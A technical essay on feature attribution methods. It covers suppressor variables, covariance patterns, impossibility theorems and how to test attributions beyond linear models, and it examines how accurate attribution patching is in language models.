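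### Unrealistic inputs in a linear model

Rozenfeld's example of an unrealistic input is a person under 16 with a driving licence. A flexible model trained on real people could output almost anything for such a person. The marginal version averages these outputs into its explanation, so an attacker could also use them to hide a model's bias.

Most of this objection does not apply when the model is linear everywhere. Changing x₂ from 2 to 1 in the running example lowers the output by 3, whether or not the rest of the input is realistic. Averaging over impossible people therefore gives the same attribution as averaging over real ones. The model's prediction for a 12-year-old driver may be meaningless as a claim about the world, but the difference between two such predictions still correctly describes the formula. An attacker also cannot give the model a different formula for unrealistic inputs,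 because the model would no longer be linear.

Part of the objection survives when one feature exactly determines another. Suppose x₂ and x₃ are always equal, and both are 1 above their average. The following models then make the same prediction for every real case:

| Model | Marginal attributions | Conditional attributions |
|---|---|---|
| 3x₂ | (3, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| 3x₃ | (0, 3) | (1.5, 1.5) |
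| 1.5x₂ + 1.5x₃ | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| 103x₂ − 100x₃ | (103, −100) | (1.5, 1.5) |

The marginal attributions differ because the models would respond differently if x₂ and x₃ stopped varying together. Someone who cares only about real cases, where the two always vary together, has no use for these differences and could reasonably prefer the conditional version. But the inputs can also stop varying together for reasons unrelated to what the data describe. If a data feed fails and x₃ drops by 1 while x₂ stays the same, the first model's output doesn't change and the last one's rises by 100, so an engineer responsible for the system would want to know which model is running.

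When the correlation is high but not perfect, the models' predictions differ on real cases, though sometimes only slightly. These small differences are also why coefficients fitted to such data can be unstable.

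## When a coefficient misleads about the data

A reference value describes a model, but people often read it as a description of the data. Even if the model is linear and the attribution is exactly right, a feature that lowered a patient's risk score by 2 may have nothing to do with the disease, or its coefficient may be mostly due to chance in the sample. A doctor who concludes from the attribution that the feature is associated with good health can therefore be wrong.

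### Features that cancel noise

Suppose the target y is −1 or 1, with equal probability, and a model has two features:

x₁ = y + noise

x₂ = noise

Suppose x₁ = y + ε and x₂ = ε, where ε is noise that averages zero and is independent of y. On its own, x₂ is useless for predicting y, but subtracting it from x₁ removes the noise, so the model x₁ − x₂ recovers y exactly. A feature like x₂ is called a suppressor because it is unrelated to the target but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

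*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. The normal level of a disease marker differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. A model given the patient's sex as well as the marker can subtract the normal level for that sex, and so diagnoses the disease more accurately than one given only the marker. A clinician who notices that sex influences the model's output may wrongly conclude that sex is linked to the disease.

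When y is −1 and the noise is 2, the input is (1, 2) and the model correctly outputs −1. Both features average zero, so the reference values with a mean baseline are (1, −2). The larger attribution goes to x₂, which is unrelated to y, while x₁, the only feature that is informative on its own, seems to push the prediction the wrong way. Conditional attributions are no better here. If the noise is normally distributed with a variance of 1, they are (−0.12, −0.88), because x₂ becomes very informative once x₁ is known.

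### Which methods credit the suppressor

In practice a suppressor usually shares only part of the other feature's noise. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse this case. The noise in x₁ and x₂ is normally distributed with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c. The best classifier is linear, and if the squares of its coefficients sum to 1, they are

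w₁ = α, w₂ = −αc·s₁/s₂, where α = 1/√(1 + (c·s₁/s₂)²)

With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.5, c·s₁/s₂ is 0.5 × √(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.63. The coefficients are about 0.85 for x₁ and −0.53 for x₂. Using x₂ cuts the variance of the noise in x₁ from 0.8 to 0.6, which raises the classifier's accuracy from 87% to 90%.

Wilming and colleagues derived what a range of methods return for this classifier. The table gives the results for x₂ with the numbers above:

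| Method | Result for the suppressor x₂ |
|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.53 |
| LIME | Roughly proportional to −0.53 |
| Partial dependence and marginal SHAP | −0.53x₂ |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.53(x₂ − x₂′) |
| Conditional SHAP | Not zero, and also depends on x₁ |
| Counterfactual explanation (the smallest change that flips the decision) | Changes x₂ as well as x₁ |
| Pixel flipping | 0.14, compared with 0.69 for x₁ |
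| Permutation importance over the whole dataset | 0.29, compared with 1.98 for x₁ |
| FIRM and M-plots | 0 |
| Haufe's pattern | 0 |

(For Integrated Gradients, the paper prints a formula with squared features, which contradicts its own definition. The table gives the correct value.)

Pixel flipping is a removal test. Here it sets a feature's coefficient to zero and measures how much the squared error rises. Removing the suppressor x₂ makes the classifier worse, so tests of this kind score methods higher for assigning it importance. FIRM and M-plots use the average output among cases that share a value of the feature. That average is the same for every value of x₂, so both methods assign x₂ zero importance.

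Wilming and colleagues warn that a suppressor's coefficient can be more than twice that of the informative feature. Coefficient times deviation is less extreme in this example, where the attributions have a standard deviation of 0.38 for x₂ and 1.13 for x₁. With these two features, the attributions of x₂ always have the smaller spread, because x₂ can cancel only noise that x₁ contains. For a single input, such as (1, 2) above, the suppressor can still get the larger share.

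### A pattern based on covariance

Stefan Haufe and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2014, in a paper on brain imaging. Instead of reading the coefficients, they calculate how each feature varies together with the model's output:

aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, f(x)) = Σⱼ Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ)wⱼ

They call the resulting list of numbers a pattern. In the example, x₂ has a variance of 0.5 and its covariance with x₁ is 0.5 × √0.8 × √0.5 = 0.32. Its entry is therefore

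a₂ = 0.32 × 0.85 − 0.5 × 0.53 = 0.27 − 0.27 = 0

The variance of x₁ is 1.8 (1 from the signal and 0.8 from the noise), so its entry in the pattern is 1.8 × 0.85 − 0.32 × 0.53 = 1.35. The classifier subtracts just enough of x₂ to make its output uncorrelated with x₂, so the pattern's entry for x₂ is zero.

The pattern can't replace the reference values, because it has only one number per feature for the whole dataset, and these numbers don't add up to any prediction. It can also be nonzero for a feature that the model doesn't use. In the running example, with variances of 1 and the same correlation of 0.5 between x₂ and x₃, the entry for x₃ is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, although its coefficient is zero. The opposite happens with the classifier, which uses a feature whose entry is zero.

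### The statistical association property

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) turn the complaint about suppressors into a general requirement, the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives nonzero importance only to features that are statistically associated with the target. They argue that the property is necessary, but not sufficient, for most of what people want from attributions: checking a model against expert knowledge, finding new scientific relationships, and deciding what to change in the world.

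By this standard, a method can satisfy the axioms for attributions and still fail. Haufe and colleagues call axioms such as sensitivity and dummy "meaningful sanity checks" that don't define what makes an explanation correct or useful. (Sundararajan and colleagues treat these two as parts of one axiom.) The model x₁ − x₂ supports this view, because its reference values satisfy completeness, dummy and linearity, but a doctor could still draw a false conclusion from them.

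In the paper with the medical example, Wilming and colleagues based a benchmark on an earlier form of the requirement. They generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 64 pixels, and trained linear classifiers on them. Some pixels carried the signal, and others carried only noise that overlapped with it. The score was the chance that a method ranked a randomly chosen signal pixel above a randomly chosen noise pixel, so 0.5 was no better than guessing. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6, SHAP and LRP did moderately well, and the pattern came close to a perfect score when the signal was strong.

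The pattern was almost certain to succeed, because the benchmark counts a pixel as important if it is associated with the target, and the pattern estimates exactly that association. Still, the result shows that LIME is unreliable for finding associated features, even on a linear model.

In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026), from the same group, point out a weakness in the statistical association property itself. Their example is a target that is the product of two independent features. (They code the features as 0 and 1, but the example works only with −1 and 1.) The target is equally likely to be −1 or 1 whatever the value of either feature alone, but the two features together determine it completely. Read literally, the property would require a method to give both features zero. This problem can't arise with a linear model that predicts the target perfectly, but it makes the property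 doubtful as a requirement for all models.

### Is the attribution wrong?

One reply to the suppressor examples is that the attribution is right about the model. Raising x₂ by 1 with x₁ fixed lowers the output of x₁ − x₂ by exactly 1. Wilming and colleagues accept this, and their benchmark paper counts suppressors among the features that influence the model. Haufe and colleagues also accept that a developer who wants to remove unused features needs to know every feature the model uses. Deleting x₂ because it is unrelated to the target would lower the classifier's accuracy from 90% to 87%.

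In the medical example, deleting the suppressor could do harm beyond reducing accuracy. An auditor might see that sex has a large attribution, suspect discrimination and ask for its removal. The model would then have only the marker, whose normal level differs by sex, and would give false alarms more often to patients of the sex with the higher normal level. Haufe and colleagues note more generally that a model may use a protected attribute only to remove its influence from another feature.

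The reply needs more care with their second example, X₁ = Y − X₂, where X₂ and Y are independent. The best model is X₁ + X₂, which equals Y exactly. Its output is therefore independent of X₂ in the data, and Haufe and colleagues question whether such a model "uses" X₂ at all. Whether changing X₂ changes the output depends on what kind of change is meant:

| Change | X₁ | X₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
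| None; Y is 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| X₂ rises by 1 in the world, so X₁ falls by 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Someone enters a higher X₂ and leaves X₁ alone | 3 | 3 | 6 |

When Haufe and colleagues write that intervening on X₂ wouldn't affect the output, they mean changing X₂ in the world. The reply is about changing the number entered into the program, and for that change the coefficient of 1 is correct. Janzing and colleagues use the same distinction to argue for marginal attributions. So the reply holds, but it supports a narrower claim than "X₂ matters". A patient or policymaker who changed X₂ itself would see no effect on the prediction.

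The coefficient also describes the data correctly if it is read as conditional on X₁. Among cases with the same X₁, those with a higher X₂ have a higher Y. A real case with Y = 6 could have the input (3, 3) shown in the last row. But an association between X₂ and Y given X₁ doesn't imply that the two are associated overall.

Reporting the two features together avoids the mistake. If Y averages 4 and X₂ averages 0, the reference values for the first row are (−1, 2). Read separately, they suggest that X₁ counted against a high prediction and X₂ in favour of it. Their total, 1, is how far Y is above its average.

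### Newer remedies

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend the pattern to nonlinear models and single predictions. Their method, PatternLocal, works in two steps:

1. Approximate the model near the input with a linear one, as LIME does.
2. Calculate each feature's covariance with the output of this linear model, giving more weight to training cases near the input, and divide by the variance of that output.

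One example uses two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and a noise term d. The features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the target is the sign of s₁s₂. The best classifier uses (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), in which x₃ only cancels noise. When s₁ is 1 and s₂ is 2, the gradient of this expression is (2, 1, −1), so the suppressor x₃ gets as much weight in magnitude as x₂. The pattern is proportional to (2, 1, 0), which gives x₃ no weight.

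The proof of this result assumes that the features vary together near the input just as they do in the whole dataset, which is only approximately true. If the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and both the signals and the noise have a variance of 1, the pattern is proportional to (11, 7, −2). The suppressor's share is much smaller than in the gradient, but it isn't zero. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the pattern approaches the gradient, so more local PatternLocal explanations remove suppressors less well.

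On synthetic images with known signal pixels, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on the nonlinear tasks. When the shapes could move and rotate and the noise was correlated, however, simple edge-detection filters did as well or better. The results on brain scans with artificial lesions were mixed. The scores below measure how far the importance would have to move to match the lesions, so lower is better:

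| Method | All regions | Only regions with importance above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 |

PatternLocal did best only after Gjølbye and colleagues discarded all but the most important regions. Even then, 83% of its importance fell outside the lesions, compared with 54% for Integrated Gradients, whose results varied much more between images. They also tuned the methods' settings, four for PatternLocal and one for LIME, on images where they knew the correct answer, which users with real data can't do.

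Martin and Haufe use causal knowledge instead. In their main example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

Breakfast has no effect on whether the patient has diabetes, but it changes what the test result means. In this example, a reading of 135 implies a probability of diabetes above 99% if the carbohydrate intake was 20, but below 1% if it was 100, because a large breakfast can account for the high reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore give high carbohydrate intake a negative attribution, as if a large breakfast protected against diabetes.

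Martin and Haufe's method, cc-Shapley, still averages a feature's added contribution over sets of other features, but it treats those other features as if someone had set them rather than observed them. Setting a patient's glucose level by hand would break its link with both carbohydrate intake and diabetes. Carbohydrate intake would then carry no information about diabetes, so it gets an attribution of zero. Glucose keeps its credit, including credit for the extra precision that comes from knowing what the patient ate. Martin and Haufe prove that the method has the statistical association property, as long as no causal effects in the data cancel exactly.

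A simulation of 3,000 random linear systems, each with eight features, compared a feature's coefficient with and without a second feature in the regression. When the second feature was mainly a common effect of the first feature and the target, as glucose is of breakfast and diabetes, including it usually changed the coefficient considerably. Treating the second feature as set left the coefficient almost unchanged.

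The method requires users to know which variables cause which. In the simulation, an algorithm could work this out because the systems were linear and the noise wasn't normally distributed, but Martin and Haufe say that finding the causal relations usually takes expert knowledge. The method also explains how the features relate to the target without using the coefficients of a particular model, so an engineer couldn't use it to find out whether the deployed model is x₁ − x₂ or x₁ alone.

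### Watermarks in image classifiers

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether attributions can distinguish informative features from uninformative ones in deep networks. They trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In one version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photos and 20% of the cat photos, so it was a useful clue. In another it appeared on half of each, and in the third it was absent.

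The first group of classifiers learned to use the watermark as a clue. Their score (on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer depended on the animal. Yet all five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance in every group, including the classifiers that had never seen a watermark in training. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the area's relative importance, while whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained at most 3%.

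Clark and colleagues conclude that the attributions mostly reflect how conspicuous parts of the image are. Part of the effect may come from the baseline. A watermark brightens the pixels, and a method that compares an image with black gives bright pixels larger deviations. They also reversed the colour coding, so that dark pixels had high values. In all three groups, two of the five methods then gave the watermark's area less importance in an image with the watermark than in the same image without it. Integrated Gradients did so only in the two groups trained on watermarked images.

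The study is strong evidence against using these methods to tell whether a clue is informative, but weaker evidence that the attributions are wrong about the models. Classifiers trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean images and 0.87 when half the images had a watermark, so the watermark had some effect on their outputs.

### Near-duplicate features

A suppressor's coefficient is stable because the best predictions depend on it. Coefficients can also mislead because the data barely determine them. This happens when two features are almost copies of each other, such as two nurses' measurements of a person's height.

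Suppose y = x₁ + x₂ + noise, where both features average zero and have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.99, and the noise has a variance of 1. An analyst fits a regression to 200 cases. The variance of the difference between the two fitted coefficients is about

2σ²/(n(1 − ρ)) = 2 × 1/(200 × 0.01) = 1

where σ² is the variance of the noise, n the number of cases and ρ the correlation. The difference between the coefficients is therefore typically off by about 1, while their sum is typically off by only 0.07. The data show that the coefficients add up to about 2, but not how to divide the 2 between them.

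Different samples could easily produce any of these models:

| Fitted model | Average squared error on new cases | Reference values when both features are 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 1.000 | (2, 2) |
| 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 1.005 | (3, 1) |
| 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ | 1.005 | (1, 3) |
| 2x₁ | 1.020 | (4, 0) |

The models predict almost equally well, and all four output 4 for this input. But refitting on a new sample could make the feature that contributed most contribute least. An attribution method that returned these values would pass the linear test every time, because each row is correct for its own model. The test can't detect that the model would have been different with another 200 cases.

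More data helps to rank the coefficients only if their true values differ. If the true values were 1.2 and 0.8, a regression on 200 cases would put them in the wrong order about a third of the time, and one on 20,000 cases almost never would. If the true values were equal, either order would be equally likely at any sample size.

*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) uses simulated data to show that additive models have the same problem. A model with the three features that directly affect the target had an average error of 0.528. A second model, in which one of those features was replaced by a feature that influences it, had an error of 0.539. Someone who saw only the second model could give a plausible but different account of what drives the target.

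### One ranking for every model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this instability into a theorem about rankings of features by global importance. They consider three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever that feature is more important in the model.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
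- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. This has nothing to do with the completeness axiom, which concerns the sum of the attributions.

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if training can produce two models that order some pair of features differently. Suppose one model gives x₁ more importance and another gives x₂ more, as in the second and third rows of the table. A complete ranking has to put one feature first, say x₁. A stable ranking then puts x₁ first for both models, so it is unfaithful to the model that relies more on x₂.

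For linear regression, Caraker and colleagues show that such pairs of models always exist among the near-best ones if the true coefficients are equal. This holds even for uncorrelated features, because a tiny change to either coefficient makes one larger than the other. Correlation allows much larger differences. If a model may exceed the lowest possible loss by ε, its coefficients can move away from equality by up to σ√(2ε/(1 − ρ)), which grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

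One study found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. That figure shouldn't be applied to linear regression, because the experiments mainly concern gradient-boosted trees, which can change when retrained on the same data with a different random seed. Ordinary regression has no random seed, so its coefficients change only when the data change.

The theorem undermines attributions less than its title suggests. Someone explaining one deployed model doesn't need a ranking that also holds for models nobody is using. If a bank runs 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, (3, 1) is the right attribution for the applicant in the table, and the other rows don't matter. Caraker and colleagues themselves distinguish explaining a particular model from explaining what a kind of model tends to learn.

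For the second purpose, they recommend training at least 25 models, averaging each feature's importance and accepting ties. In the example, averaging the reference values over many samples would give about (2, 2). Conditional attributions share credit between correlated features, so they give nearly the same result with a single model, (2.01, 1.99) for the second row and (1.99, 2.01) for the third. The order of the two features still flips, as the theorem requires, but the values hardly change. Reporting one total for the pair is simpler, since it is 4 in every row and would typically vary by only about 0.14 from sample to sample.

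## What success on linear models shows about nonlinear ones

A method that passes the linear test computes wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) correctly. Most people want attributions for neural networks and other nonlinear models, where even a correct attribution is less informative.

On a linear model, dividing a feature's attribution by its deviation gives its coefficient. In the running example, x₁ has an attribution of 4 and a deviation of 2, so its coefficient is 4/2 = 2. For x₂ it is −3/−1 = 3. Someone who has never seen the formula can then predict the effect of any change. Raising x₁ from 3 to 3.5 will add 1 to the output, and lowering it from 3 to −10 will subtract 26. This fails only for a feature at its baseline value, where the division is 0/0.

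An explanation of one prediction can therefore also be used to work out how to change the next one. If an applicant's above-average income raised their score in a linear model, earning more would raise it further. In a nonlinear model, earning more might not raise the score.

### One attribution, two slopes

The models f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² each have a single feature. Both output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so any method that satisfies completeness gives x an attribution of 1 in both. But the slope at the input is 1 for f and −1 for g.

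| x changes from 1 to | Output predicted from the attribution | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.08 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

For g, the prediction is right only when x is returned to the baseline. Halving x doesn't change the output, and raising x lowers the output.

With one feature, the attribution divided by the deviation is the average slope between the baseline and the input. The slope of g falls steadily from 3 to −1, so its average is 1. If a model's slope changes by at most M per unit, the slope at the input can differ from this average by at most M/2 times the size of the deviation. For f, M is 0, so the attribution gives the slope exactly. For g, M is 4, so the bound allows any slope from −1 to 3 at the input. Attributions therefore predict the effects of changes well when the model is nearly straight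 between the baseline and the input, but a test on linear models can't show whether a different model is nearly straight there.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues generalize this kind of example in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024). They consider people who use attributions to predict how a model would respond to changed inputs. Such a person may want to know whether the output rises or falls as a feature changes near the input, or whether the model relies on a spurious feature. A rejected applicant may want to know what to change to get a better decision, a problem known as recourse.

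The theorem makes assumptions about the attribution method, the models and the baseline:

- The method is complete. It is also linear in a weak sense: on an additive model, each feature gets the attribution that its own term would get alone. Integrated Gradients and marginal SHAP qualify. Conditional SHAP doesn't, because correlation moves credit between terms.
- The class of possible models is rich enough that a model can behave in different ways near the input and make up for it elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Linear models don't, because their slope near the input is their slope everywhere.
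- The baseline, or some of the background data, lies outside the region that the question is about.

The proof constructs two models that have the same attributions but behave differently near the input. Suppose the input is x = 1, the baseline is x = 0, and the question is whether the output rises or falls as x goes from 0.9 to 1.1.

1. Near the input, let one model follow the rising line x and the other the falling line 2 − x. Both output 1 at the input.
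2. Continue each model to the left so that it outputs 0 at the baseline. The rising line already does. The falling one is at 1.1 when x is 0.9, so connect that point to 0 with a straight line.
3. By completeness, x gets an attribution of 1 in both models. If there are other features, give both models the same terms for them, and those attributions match too.

Anyone who sees only the attributions has to give the same answer for both models. If they answer "rises" with probability p, they are right about the rising model with probability p and about the falling one with probability 1 − p. Their average accuracy across the two models is therefore 1/2, the same as tossing a coin. With background data instead of a single baseline, the construction has to match the models' average outputs, which is possible because the models' behavior away from the input can still be chosen freely.

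The axioms that make exact tests possible on additive models also prevent attributions from reflecting the shape of a feature's curve near the input. Under them, a feature's attribution can depend only on the curve's value at the input and either its value at the baseline or its average over the background.

A worst case of this kind doesn't prove that attributions are misleading for ordinary trained networks. But the problem can also occur without a kink like the one in the falling model. The polynomial g is smooth, yet with a baseline of 0, its attribution is positive for every input between 0.75 and 1.5, where its slope is negative.

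*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* shows that complete and linear methods, such as Integrated Gradients, can't be guaranteed to answer questions about changed inputs better than chance. Taimeskhanov and Garreau take this to mean that a large positive attribution doesn't show that a feature is important. That is right if "important" refers to changes near the input. But the theorem doesn't rule out using attributions to report that moving x from 0 to 1 raises both f and g by 1.

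It also leaves several ways to answer the question about changes. The gradient, which isn't complete, distinguishes f from g, but only for small changes. Moving the baseline close to the input also works. With a baseline of 0.9, x gets an attribution of 0.1 in f and −0.08 in g, so both signs are right. The most direct way is to run the model on the changed input, and one run is enough to find out what happens at x = 1.1. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then querying the model repeatedly, which can do better than attributions.

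### Methods that disagree on interactions

A linear test also can't show how a method divides the joint effect of several features. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value with a fixed baseline agree on every smooth additive model. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) shows that they also agree on simple products such as x₁x₂ or x₁x₂x₃.

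They disagree on x₁x₂². At the input (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the output rises from 0 to 1, and the methods divide this increase as follows:

- Integrated Gradients gives (1/3, 2/3). At a fraction α of the way along the line, the gradient is α² for x₁ and 2α² for x₂, and these average 1/3 and 2/3.
- The Shapley value gives (1/2, 1/2). The output stays at 0 until both features are revealed, so the one revealed last gets the whole increase, and each feature comes last in half of the orders.

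Integrated Gradients gives x₂ more credit because squaring makes the output more sensitive to it along the path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value uses the model's output only at the four points where each feature has either its baseline value or its actual value. x₁x₂² and x₁x₂ are identical at those points, so the Shapley value splits the credit equally. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) criticises this equal split for ignoring the geometry between the baseline and the input.

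The criticism is reasonable for a feature that can change gradually, such as income, but weaker for a yes-or-no feature. If x₂ can only be 0 or 1, then x₂² = x₂, so the two formulas give the same output for every possible input. The Shapley values are also the same, but Integrated Gradients gives x₂ half the credit under one formula and two thirds under the other, because it evaluates the model at values that never occur, such as x₂ = 0.4.

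The larger of two numbers, max(x₁, x₂), also separates the methods. At (1, 3), with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives (0, 3) and the Shapley value gives (0.5, 2.5). (Feng and colleagues print a rule under which Integrated Gradients would give (1, 3) here, but that sums to 4 when the output is 3.)

To see how much this matters on tabular data, Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo ran two simulations. In each, they generated 10,000 cases from a known function, trained a neural network with ReLU units on them, and compared the two methods at 100 random inputs. The first function was additive, with five curves including a cube and an exponential. The methods agree exactly on that function but not quite on the network, because the network learns the function only approximately and so contains small interactions. The second function had eight features and several interactions, among them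 0.5x₃x₄² and 2max(x₅, x₆). The differences between the methods were larger in this simulation, and about the same size on the network as on the function.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the differences are "not excessively big", and they prefer the Shapley value because it also works on tree models, which have no useful gradient. Their choice of baseline helps the methods agree. They set every feature's baseline to 0.5, and for 0.5x₃x₄² at the input (2, 2) this gives:

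| Baseline | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (1.31, 2.63) | (1.59, 2.34) |
| (0, 0) | (1.33, 2.67) | (2, 2) |

With a zero baseline, the gap for each feature rises from 0.28 to 0.67. The simulations also compare the methods only with each other, and two methods can give similar attributions for a network that has learned the wrong function.

### The same formula inside language models

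Researchers also apply coefficient times deviation to a network's internal activations, the numbers that its parts pass to one another. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that attribution methods for features and for internal components use the same techniques and differ mainly in what they give credit to.

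Activation patching measures an activation's effect directly. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* illustrates it with a sentence about John and Mary going to a store. The next word should be "Mary" if the sentence ends "John gave the bag to", and "John" if it ends "Mary gave the bag to". A researcher runs a language model on one version, replaces a single activation with its value from the other version, and records how much the model's preference between the two names shifts. This is occlusion with the activation's value from the other version as the baseline.

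Every replacement needs its own run of the model, and there can be a great many. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for one prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once with the formula

(a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

where a is the activation in the current run, a′ is its value in the other run, and M is the output being measured. Two runs and one gradient calculation are enough for every activation in the model. The gradient takes the place of the coefficient, so the estimate would be exact if M were linear in the activation.

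When x moves from 1 to 0 on g, the estimate has the wrong sign. The change in x and the slope at 1 are both −1, so the formula predicts that the output will rise by 1, but it falls by 1. When x moves from 0 to 1, the slope at the start is 3, so the formula predicts a rise of 3 instead of 1. The choice of starting point therefore matters. Nanda takes the gradient on the sentence with the altered name, while Kramár and colleagues take it on the original. On a linear model the gradient is the same in both runs, so testing on one would not reveal that a program used the wrong run.

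Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why the estimate misses important activations:

- The gradient can be nearly flat at the starting point. Attention, the mechanism by which a language model decides which earlier words to use, turns scores into weights between 0 and 1. With two words to choose from, a score difference of 6 gives a weight of 0.998 and a slope of only 0.0025. If patching brings the difference down to 0, the weight falls by 0.50, but the formula predicts a fall of 0.015.
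- Effects can nearly cancel. Suppose an activation raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total of 1. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, at −9.9, the estimated total is 0.1.

The corrected method recalculates the attention weights instead of using their slope. It also repeats the estimate, removing the gradient through a different layer each time, to disrupt cancellation.

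The size of the replacement matters too. Nanda found the estimates decent for small activations, such as the output of a single attention head, and bad for the residual stream, which carries the running total of all the layers' outputs. One suspected cause was LayerNorm, which rescales this total. But *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that estimates for the residual stream were not significantly better in a version of GPT-2 retrained to work without LayerNorm.

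### How large the errors are

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the error in 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. They averaged the error over the five components with the largest real effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of real effects.

| Task | Error of the simple estimate | Error after a five-step correction |
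|---|---|---|
| Names, as in Nanda's example (5 models) | 15–22% | 3–18% |
| Comparing two-digit numbers (4 models) | 7–44% | 7–23% (3 models) |
| Recalling a fact (5 models) | 42–69% | 32–64% |

Larger models were not reliably better. The two largest, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, had errors of 53% and 61% on facts.

The correction adds a term for curvature, which for a single number is half the curvature times the square of the change. On g, the curvature is −4, so the term is ½ × (−4) × 1 = −2, and the predicted change from 1 to 0 becomes 1 − 2 = −1, which is exact. Most models aren't quadratic, and the correction can overshoot when the change is large. On the name task with Pythia-410M, a small language model, a single correction raised the error from 22% to 47%. Dividing the change into five steps lowered it to 18%.

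Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the changed activation. The curvature of the whole network was between 2 and 66 times that of the individual neuron, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so checking each neuron's own nonlinearity is not enough. They suggest dividing the size of the curvature term by the size of the simple estimate and distrusting the estimate if the ratio is high. For g, the ratio is 2. With a threshold of 0.3 on Pythia-410M, this check caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off.

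Some of the reported error may have arisen because the estimates and the measurements did not describe exactly the same replacement. By completeness, Integrated Gradients applied to a single activation should equal the effect of replacing that activation, given enough steps. If the approximation were the only problem, the error should have shrunk towards zero as steps were added, but on the same Pythia task it was 17% with 10 steps and 19% with about 40. If the replacements did differ, the percentages overstate how badly the simple formula approximates the model.

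Errors are also partly predictable. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the error on GPT-2, and that a component's error tended to recur from prompt to prompt. Averaging over more prompts doesn't remove an error that keeps the same sign. The researchers measured some effects exactly and used the errors in those estimates to adjust the others. This cut the error by 75% to 79% for average effects on factual tasks. But it raised the error by 52% on the name task with one model, so the errors measured on a few prompts don't always carry over.

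In other models the estimate can fail altogether. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation (0.09) between estimated and measured effects in π0.5, a model that controls robots. Changes to words about direction had the largest positive estimated effect of any kind of change, but their measured effect was negative.

These errors do less harm if researchers use the estimates only to decide what to measure. Nanda presents attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, and Kramár and colleagues check the highest-ranked components by replacing them. The estimates can be good enough for that. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the formula to the connections between components and identified the parts of a network responsible for a task better than earlier automated methods.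 In Zhang and Wang's test on GPT-2, the simple estimate found 95% of the 20 attention heads that mattered most for the name task. But checking only the highest-ranked components misses any that the estimate ranks too low. One head was 7th by real effect but 27th by the estimate, which understated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

### Test models to use after the linear one

To get evidence about nonlinear models, a tester can add the complications one at a time, using models whose correct attributions are still known.

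| Test model | Input, with a zero baseline | Correct attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Additive curves: 3x₁ − 2x₁² + x₂³ | (1, 2) | (1, 8) |
| One interaction: x₁x₂² + 2x₃ | (1, 1, 1) | Integrated Gradients: (1/3, 2/3, 2); Shapley value: (1/2, 1/2, 2) |
| A network trained on a known function | Any | Calculated exactly from the network |

On the additive curves, every complete method that satisfies the dummy and linearity axioms must give (1, 8). Integrated Gradients computed with a single step, which is exact on a linear model, gives (−1, 24).

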